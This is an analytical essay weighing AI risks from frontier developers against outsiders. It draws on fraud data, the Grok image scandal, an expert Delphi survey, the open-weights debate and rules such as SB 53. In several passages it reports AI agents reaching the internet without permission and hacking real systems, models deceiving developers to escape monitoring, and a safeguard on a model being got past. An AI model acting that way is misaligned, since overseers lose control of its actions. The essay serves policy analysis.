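Fraud statistics measure losses, which is more useful than counting news stories, but they rarely show how much AI contributed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, but that figure covers all internet crime, including scams that needed no AI.

OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) attributes $14 billion in losses to scammers' use of AI. The figure is an estimate for crypto scams in general from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis did identify AI as a major cause of the increase, but nobody knows how much of the $14 billion victims would have lost without AI, so the figure doesn't measure AI's marginal risk.

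If AI accounted for even a tenth of the $14 billion, that would be $1.4 billion lost in one year to one type of fraud. No accident at a frontier developer has a publicly known cost close to that. By the simplest measure, harm recorded so far, outsiders have clearly caused more than the companies and governments building frontier models.

### Why counting incidents can mislead

Of the 25 influence operations in the summer batch, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake videos around its election and searched local news for earlier cases. The search preserved reports that foreign media had ignored, but it also makes the group's size weak evidence of how common such operations are. Atherton warns against treating the size of any of the groups as a measure of frequency.

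Each incident also counts once, however serious it is. A scam platform linked to $75 million in proceeds has one entry, as do a $13,000 extortion attempt with a cloned voice and a fake photograph of a missing puppy used to get money for a vet's bill. A deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part, also has one entry. If the system did play a part, a government would rank much higher by deaths than by number of entries.

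Public databases are worst at recording what happens inside companies. A scam victim can go to a newspaper the same day, but the public learned about OpenAI's agents on DSEWiki more than three months after they began posting there. MIT's figure of 2% before deployment partly reflects this secrecy. It may also leave out internal deployment, since a model that staff already use could count as deployed.

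Misuse by outsiders also goes unrecorded. Many fraud victims tell nobody, and a criminal who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer. Giving more weight to one side therefore cannot correct the totals.

The mix of incidents is also changing. The AI Incident Database (2026) reported a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents between February and April, though deepfake scams remained prominent. More agent incidents followed in late July, too late to be included in Atherton's summer count.

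### Who was the source of the Grok images?

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Grok's developer, xAI, also owned X, where Grok posted many of the images in public replies. On 9 January 2026 the company limited image requests on X to paying users. On 14 January it said it was blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

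| Reading of "source" | Where the Grok images count |
|---|---|
| Whose system did the harm? | The builder's, since xAI trained Grok, ran it and owned the site that published the images |
| Whose decision, besides the users', could have prevented it? | The builder's, at any moment |
| Who used the system on purpose to cause harm? | Outsiders, who chose the victims and asked for the images |
| Did a builder direct the system, or did outsiders use a model they had access to? | Mostly outsiders, though the builder's own chatbot posted the results |

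The January restrictions are good evidence for the second row, because xAI needed only days to change what millions of users could do. Nobody could have restricted users of an open-weight image model in this way. The users' intent also matters, because Grok would not have made these images without their requests.

The people who maintain incident databases have to settle such questions case by case. The AI Incident Database lists an incident's developer and deployer separately. When criminals used a deepfake of the engineering firm Arup's finance chief to steal $25 million from the company, the database listed the deployer as "Scammers". By the same logic, xAI would be both the developer and the deployer of Grok, and Grok's users would be neither.

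Two smaller Grok cases in Atherton's list show how much a title's wording can affect who gets blamed. In one title, Grok generated images after X users asked it to remove the redactions from photographs of women and children in the Epstein files. In the other, a Pennsylvania man allegedly used Grok to create sexual images of children. Both titles describe a user's request and a developer's tool, but a reader who sorted incidents by the subject of the title would blame Grok for the first and the man for the second.

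Images from the January scandal could fall into two of MIT's categories. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts humiliating or sexual imagery under fraud and manipulation, a form of malicious misuse. The full version of the same list puts child sexual abuse material under toxic content, which belongs to a different category. If researchers counted images instead of entries, this scandal could include more images than every other sexual-image case in the database, and their choice of category would largely determine whether builders or outsiders accounted for more of the total.

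### What 272 experts expected

Surveys can cover dangers that have not happened yet. One such survey, published by Saeri and colleagues in June 2026, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

The 272 participants came from 37 countries. To qualify, each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Most worked at universities or other research organisations. Nine worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government.

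The researchers held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only those of the 24 risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

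They also considered two futures. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no further measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
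| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) and power centralisation are the categories closest to the claim that the largest risks come from those building frontier models, while weapons and cyberattacks are closest to the claim that they come from outsiders. The average severities are almost identical, and the intervals for catastrophe overlap so much that another panel could easily rank the categories differently.

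Fraud dominates the incident records but was not among the panel's five most severe risks. The panel put the chance of fraud causing a catastrophe between 5% and 10%, assuming pragmatic mitigations. The experts evidently expected scams to do a great deal of damage, but not often to be catastrophic.

Mitigations reduced the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half and the estimate for power centralisation by about two fifths. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high starting estimates have more room to fall, but that can't explain this difference, because the estimate for competitive dynamics started slightly lower. The panel may have thought that rules could slow a race more easily than they could break up concentrated power. But the survey left the mitigations vague, so one expert might have imagined safety tests and another a treaty.

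The researchers also asked everyone to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%, a difference of fewer than ten people.

Participants agreed much more about responsibility. They rated developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly every risk, and gave users a much smaller role. One participant objected that if knife makers were more responsible than people who stab others, they would end up making blunt knives. The ratings support the view that danger comes from whoever could prevent it, but they don't show that developers cause most of the harm, because they combined the duty to act, the ability to do so and contribution to the harm.

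### What the categories mix together

As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, the weapons and cyberattacks category ranges from national autonomous weapons programmes to lone actors with off-the-shelf tools, so the panel's 21.0% for it covers more than the danger from outsiders. If each catastrophe in the category had a single culprit, outsiders would have to account for about 86% of that 21.0% to match the 18.0% for power centralisation.

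The category behind the 18.0% also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the figure isn't an estimate of the danger from coups either. One participant supported a high rating by pointing out that ten companies made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Another was thinking of start-ups that bigger rivals might force out of the market. Both concerns are real, but neither requires anyone to seize control of a country.

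Dangerous capabilities, the category with the highest chance of catastrophe, covers mass harm from a capable model, whether the cause is a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. Both sides can cite it as support, so it doesn't settle the question either.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the figures together because the categories overlap. The chance of at least one catastrophe from competition or power centralisation would be 34.6% if the two never coincided, well above the figure for weapons and cyberattacks. It would fall to 18.0%, below that figure, if every catastrophe from competition were also one of power centralisation. A race could also lead a company to release a model that terrorists then use, which would count as a catastrophe from both competition and weapons or cyberattacks.

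### What the experts may have meant by "catastrophe"

More than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths counted as catastrophic. Some participants treated the financial threshold as a total for the five years, or an average of $20 billion a year. One wrote that AI-enabled scams had already passed that rate. On this view, fraud would become catastrophic by 2030 if it continued at that rate, even without a new disaster.

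On that reading, the $14 billion that Chainalysis estimated for crypto scams would total $70 billion over five years even without growth. Other kinds of fraud could easily make up the rest if AI were responsible for all of the fraud. Another participant noted that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would also reach the limit, even in a future that went well overall. A pandemic, widespread scams and lost pay among programmers could therefore all raise the same percentage.

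In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), Vasco Grilo asked how different the estimates would be if they covered every source of each risk, with or without AI. If they would be similar, experts may be attributing old dangers to AI simply because it is becoming widespread. The study did not include a comparison with a world without AI, so it cannot rule this out.

The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its risks, and each participant rated the areas they had chosen to work on. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. However, the tournaments defined a catastrophe much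 more strictly, as about 800 million deaths, which partly explains the gap between their figures and the survey's.

A general tendency to worry would raise the ratings in every category but might not change their order. A separate problem is that different people rated different risks. About 68 participants claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. If people who study weapons are more pessimistic than people who study markets, weapons will rank higher even if the dangers are equal.

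The answers are also a year old. The last round ended in November 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 and the entry of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. Those events gave each side some of its best evidence, and nobody knows how the same panel would rate the risks now.

### Other rankings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, much as Grey and Segerie do. It does not rank the risks from those who build frontier models against the risks from others. The evidence it describes is strongest for harms that already happen, such as scams and cyberattacks, while experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The report has no separate section on seizures of power by companies or governments.

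Forecasters have produced clearer estimates for specific dangers. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a difficult test. That estimate fell to 0.4% with well-guarded closed models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

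A yearly chance of 1.5% adds up to about 7% over five years. That is a third of the Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks, even though the institute's threshold was a tenth as many deaths as the panel's. The difference makes sense if the Delphi panel was thinking mainly of cyberattacks, wars and financial losses, or if it was more pessimistic.

The institute's study did not cover accidents inside AI companies or coups. Forethought's 23% estimate covers takeovers, but it is not directly comparable with the biosecurity figure because the two involve different periods, losses and kinds of judgement. A useful ranking would need one panel to estimate deaths and losses by 2030 separately for developers' own systems, governments, customers of closed models and people with downloaded models.

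## Does spreading AI widely reduce one danger and increase the other?

Spreading AI widely tends to reduce the danger of concentrated power and increase the danger of misuse. If only a few trusted holders have the most capable models, criminals find them harder to get, but everyone else depends on those holders. If a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can monopolize that model or keep terrorists from getting it.

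Knowing which danger is larger would not settle which policy is safer, because a policy may barely affect the larger danger. To use invented numbers, builders might have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and outsiders a 1% chance. If publishing a model's weights lowered the builders' figure to 2.8% and raised the outsiders' to 1.5%, the sum would rise from 4% to 4.3%, and publishing would be a mistake even though the builders are the larger danger. If it lowered the builders' figure to 2% instead, the sum would fall to 3.5%, and publishing would be the right choice.

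### Depending on a few companies

Ben Brooks, former head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, argues for openness in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He was responding to OpenAI, which had published gpt-oss that summer but kept the stronger GPT-5 closed, and to Meta, which had suggested that summer that it might not publish its most capable future models. Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to automate their work but can only rent the tools from a handful of companies.

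Users can check an open model for hidden flaws before building it into a product. Specialists can adapt it to their field, and by August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to trust a company's promise to keep patient data private.

Users of closed models depend on governments too. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards against use for hacking, according to Fortune (2026). It also asked OpenAI to limit initial access to GPT-5.6 Sol. The government may have had good reasons, but a few officials decided who could use some of the world's best models. They could not have taken back a model people had already downloaded.

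Brooks wants governments to allow open models by default and restrict them only on solid evidence of serious harm. When he wrote, he thought the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". The hacking abilities of 2026 models have made that judgement out of date, so his standard now supports more caution. Even then, he accepted that governments could require outside evaluations before a release.

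Open models reduce dependence on AI companies more than they reduce the risk of a coup. A small business can switch to an open model if its supplier raises prices. But a government facing a hostile AI company would need a model about as good as the company's private one, and enough chips to run it on a similar scale. The best open-weight model is about three months behind, and even that gap could be too large if AI greatly sped up research.

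### Do open models help defenders?

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a single failure can also affect a great many people.

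Hugging Face's response to the July break-in is the best example in their favour. The company first tried to analyse thousands of recorded actions by the intruders with leading closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the passwords and other secrets in the records never left the company.

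David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, took this as proof that safeguards on American models hurt defenders. Hugging Face, however, said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The developer of a closed model could reduce the problem by checking defenders' identities in advance and refusing fewer of their requests. But many small organisations would not think of registering until after an attack, and some would still not want to send stolen passwords to another company.

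Amodei did not sign the letter. In a statement published by Anthropic, he agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against that weapon could take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

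Both sides can be right, because defenders can repair software much faster than they can produce a vaccine.

### Who benefits from each position?

Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics including Sacks said scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI and Google then signed the letter, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was now the only frontier developer that had declined to sign.

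| Company | Main AI business | Position on the letter | How open models affect its business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Led the effort | Anyone who runs a model needs chips |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing power and sells software | Signed | Customers can run open models on its computers |
| Hugging Face | Hosts open models | Signed | More open models bring more users |
| OpenAI and Google | Sell mostly closed models | Signed within days | Open models compete with their best products |
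| Anthropic | Sells closed models | Did not sign | Open models compete with all its models |

Nearly every company's position could help its business, but business interests do not fully explain the positions. OpenAI signed a letter in favour of its competitors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also warned in August that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*), although OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed.

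Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. He says such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. His position goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes it more believable. But he also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on the answers of a rival's model), which would help Anthropic.

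These companies' commercial interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't make the claims false. Hugging Face makes money from open models, but closed models did refuse to help it. Vaccines would take a long time to make even if Anthropic had nothing to gain from customers fearing open models.

### Six months to prepare

Scott Alexander expects powerful open-weight models to prove unsustainable eventually, but he would not spend political effort on banning them now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates that closed models are about six months ahead. He argues that if the closed models are aligned and the open ones are dangerous, people will have those six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models, and defenders will still have the stronger AI afterward.

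The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The leading closed models are trustworthy. Alexander concedes that nobody yet knows how to align AI.
- The lead lasts. Distillation can shorten it.
- People use the time. Anthropic's partners did so with Mythos Preview, but other developers might not share a dangerous model with defenders.
- Six months is long enough. That may be true of many software flaws, but it is much less likely for a new disease.
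- Nobody steals the closed models in the meantime.

The lead also creates a danger that Alexander's argument leaves out. For six months, the leading company has better AI than anyone who might need to restrain it. A longer lead gives the public more time to prepare for outsiders, but also gives the leader a better chance to overpower everyone else.

Alexander answers that AI will make bioterrorist attacks twice as effective long before it makes them a thousand times more effective. The median attack on a list he consulted killed nobody, and he argues that a government will react as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills even two people.

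Alexander himself raises the best objection, that there might be no attack during the interval. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, so if AI doubled attackers' effectiveness every two months, the interval would last about 18 months. If attempts came at random, once every three years on average, the chance of no attempt in those 18 months would be about 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more common, but if they became twice as frequent, the chance of no attempt would still be about 37%. These rates are invented, but they show that a warning attack is far from certain.

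A late ban on publishing model weights could not remove copies that people already had, so it would have to come before much more dangerous weights were public. An American ban would not stop Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

### Several equal rivals

A government could try to prevent one company from dominating by keeping several at the same level. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange precisely, and that a tighter race would leave companies less slack to align and control their models.

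A company with a six-month lead can spend five months on safety tests and still release first. If it is tied with a rival, even a week of extra testing could put it behind. Strong open-weight models add to the pressure to release quickly, because a developer has less time to earn back the cost of a model if customers will soon be able to download one nearly as good.

Wider access can therefore make any one builder less able to seize power but make all of them more likely to have an accident. Someone worried mainly about coups has good reason to want close competition, while someone worried about runaway agents may prefer a leader with time to spare. That time helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and a company can just as easily use it to extend its lead.

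### Open models also come from big companies

Most strong open-weight models come from large technology companies such as Alibaba, Meta and Amazon, so the choice between "a few companies" and "everyone" is not clear-cut. Users can keep the models they have downloaded, but they rely on these companies for the next ones. Brooks admits that only firms with other profitable businesses may be able to give frontier models away, and perhaps only for a time.

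A closed model's capabilities can still spread if someone steals its weights. If the thief is a state that keeps them secret, the public gets none of the benefits of openness. Hospitals can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems, and independent researchers can't study it. Theft can therefore add the risks of release to the risks of concentration. Distillation has a similar but weaker effect because it transfers only some of the model's abilities, without the weights.

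Amodei worries most about an authoritarian government that builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services, and a rule on publishing weights would not affect such a model.

### Losing influence without a coup

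Some harm might occur without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over their societies even if every AI system did what its owner asked and nobody tried to seize power.

They begin with the reasons economies and governments serve people at all. Votes and consumer choices are part of the explanation. Kulveit and colleagues think that the need for human work may matter even more. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could remove those needs step by step:

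1. Companies replace workers with AI because those that refuse lose business to cheaper rivals.
2. People earn less, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and use AI in offices, courts and police forces, so they have less reason to keep citizens satisfied.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public opinion over to further automation.

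Each decision can be legal and sensible for the person who makes it. The usual remedies may also replace one problem with another. If a government pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, they can still buy food, but they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford basic necessities.

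The main objection is that owners and voters would stop this if their AI systems obeyed them. LessWrong commenters on *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that shareholders would still own the companies and could collect the profits. Voters could ask an honest AI adviser what was coming and elect politicians who promised to prevent it. If most people lost influence anyway, some humans would presumably gain it, which would concentrate power rather than disempower everyone.

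This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is less reassuring to someone who lives on wages and owns no shares. Another commenter noted that an AI can follow a person's wishes and still leave them badly off. For example, someone who would rather not think about a distant problem may get an assistant that helps them ignore it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements and open conflict. People who are losing their livelihoods are likely to resist. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance would be most effective before AI had replaced many of them.

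American economic data showed little sign of the first steps by spring 2026. In May, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cited the journalist Derek Thompson's finding that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. A slow process could still begin later, and 2030 may be too early to see much of it.

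Publishing weights would not clearly help. It would spread ownership of AI, but cheap open models could make it easier for companies to replace staff.

### Resilience instead of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should worry less about who holds powerful models and more about how well society can withstand harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that concentrating control might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen abuse by powerful people and companies. They doubt that a compromise between the two risks would work.

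They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Their May 2026 essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium that is hard to make and can be tracked. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so they think restrictions can delay its spread by a few months at most.

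They also expect restrictions to grow. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to limit open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps even researchers' freedom to move between countries. A cheaper training method could still make the capability widely available, leaving a government that had built no other defences unprotected.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend money on testing the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for reporting software flaws, and checks of synthetic DNA orders. These measures work whoever the attacker is. Good passwords and up-to-date software make a hospital harder to break into for a ransomware gang with a downloaded model, a spy with a stolen one, or a developer's runaway agent. Such measures largely avoid the conflict between restricting models and releasing them.

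But part of their programme does not. They also recommend competition, open releases and several independent regulators, and they acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They propose going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can change course by abolishing a subsidy or a regulator, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

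A few months can also matter more than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Defenders used the months after the Mythos announcement to find thousands of flaws. Resilience takes time to build, and a short restriction can provide some of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could help defenders prepare.

Their 2025 essay was probably too confident that misbehaving AI would be shut down quickly. They argued that a robot that broke the law to finish an errand would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI did not begin stopping its test runs until 54 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission, though the damage was limited, as they would expect.

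They acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to act together, while a president can impose some restrictions alone. Restrictions on AI companies are therefore easier to start, even where better defences would protect people for longer.

### Options between closed and open

Developers and governments also have options between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights. The table compares the likely effects of four of these with the effects of keeping a model inside the company.

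| Option | Effect on misuse by outsiders | Effect on the holders' power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Rises in steps, with time to stop | Falls as access widens | Another developer may publish first |
| Early access for defenders | Falls if they fix flaws in time | Falls a little, but the developer chooses who gets help | Small organisations may miss out |
| Selling any model used internally | Rises, though the seller can monitor customers | Falls a good deal | Dangerous models may reach customers sooner |
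| Access shared among several institutions | Rises a little | Falls if no single member can cut off the others | More places for thieves to attack |

**Staged release.** In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel propose stricter conditions for more capable models. Developers might eventually give the most sensitive weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This is safer than publishing them, but verified users can still leak or misuse their copies, and a licence may not stop them. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

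The larger difficulty is that other developers need not be as cautious, so a staged release can protect the public only until someone else publishes an equally dangerous model. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, after OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

**Early access for defenders**, which Anthropic provided through Project Glasswing, is the most attractive option for reducing the risk of hacking, because defenders can fix flaws before criminals get the same tool. It does little about concentrated power, since the developer chooses the defenders and can exclude critics or competitors. An independent body could choose them instead and reserve places for hospitals and volunteer software projects.

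Under Cotra's proposed rule, a company could sell access to its internal models through its own service without publishing the weights, so it could still monitor customers. Governments and rivals could then use the same models to defend themselves.

The rule would conflict with release pauses like Anthropic's, because a company would have to sell a new model or stop using it internally. That might be useful, because a model too dangerous for paying customers may also be too dangerous to run on the company's own systems. But companies need to test a model before they sell it, and a company could call almost any internal use a test. It could also set a price that nobody would pay. An outside body would have to check both the tests and the prices.

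A developer could share a model with several institutions, such as a university, a court's technical advisers, an allied government and a rival company. The institutions could check it for hidden loyalties, and no chief executive or president would have sole access to the best AI advice. How well this works depends on who runs each institution's copy.

If five institutions each held the weights and each had an independent 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 9.6%. If only the developer held the weights, the chance would be 2%, but the developer, or a government that controlled it, could cut off everyone else. With three holders, the chance of at least one theft would be 5.9%, and placing the holders in different countries would make it hard for any one government to cut off the rest.

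These options work better in combination. For a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack, a developer could give defenders a few months' head start, then sell access to everyone, and consider publishing the weights once most people had installed the important fixes. For a model that could help make a pandemic virus, a short head start would achieve little. The developer could instead let vetted laboratories use the model through a monitored service, allow several independent institutions to inspect it, and keep the weights private until defences against new diseases were much faster.

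## What rules would address the danger from builders?

If builders are the main source of danger, rules have to cover AI models while they are still inside the company. Developers would have to report incidents and near misses and let outsiders test their systems, and governments would need limits on their own use of AI. If outsiders are the main source, the rules that matter most are those that govern who may publish a model's weights, host copies or sell access to them, and those that strengthen society's defenses, for example by making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Tests before release help with both dangers if someone has the power to stop a launch.

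In late 2026, the binding rules in America and Europe mostly required developers to publish safety plans and report some kinds of incidents. They covered little of what happened inside the companies and almost nothing that governments did.

### What the existing rules require

| Rule | Does it cover internal deployment? | Who receives reports? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through safety plans and confidential risk summaries | The state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
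| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, through similar safety plans | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Partly, and mainly for models that will go on sale in Europe | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |
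| The White House accord of 29 September 2026 | It covers training, but internal use only if that counts as deployment | A committee of the company's own board | None |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* was the first such law in the United States. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they think somebody could soon be killed or injured, according to CalMatters (2025).

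The law's definition of an incident has a large gap. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody in 2026, so the company probably had no duty to report most of what they did.

A broader definition could have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident to California within 15 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian agency. OpenAI still would not have had to tell Australia.

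Aviation has a better system for near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and their regulator usually waives penalties for pilots who report. Few countries have anything similar for AI. Of the 24 countries Qiao and colleagues examined, at most seven had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

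SB 53 also applies only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. As training methods improve, a developer could build a more dangerous model while staying below the computing threshold.

Critics, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, object that the law leaves too much to the companies. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) acknowledges that the law holds developers to their published commitments, but argues that transparency alone is not enough. A company can also limit what the law holds it to by promising less.

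The law's defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives public bodies some power to check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar law in Illinois, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

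This defence depends on useful evidence becoming public. The internal-use summaries are confidential, so outside researchers cannot check them. The Office of Emergency Services must give legislators its first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that report lists almost nothing after a summer in which three leading developers admitted their models had hacked real systems, the definition will look much too narrow. Even Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

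SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers, which could expose problems that incident reports don't cover. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees told management, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not monitoring new models well enough during tests. According to the report, they were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

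### Europe's code

The EU's code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. But the AI Act behind the code is binding, so a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The code asks developers to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

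The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, and it can also make a company withdraw a model from the European market. These powers make the European rules the strongest of the four. But the rules cover only models on the European market, so a research model that its developer never meant to sell, like the main one involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, could fall outside them.

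Even the European fines may be too small to change a company's behaviour in a close race. In the hypothetical race described earlier, a company expected to gain $40 billion by skipping two months of safety tests. A fine of 3% of turnover would cancel that gain only if its yearly turnover exceeded $1.3 trillion. The American fines are far smaller. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that. A power to block untested models would work better than a fine, because a company could not win the market by skipping the tests.

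### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
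- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

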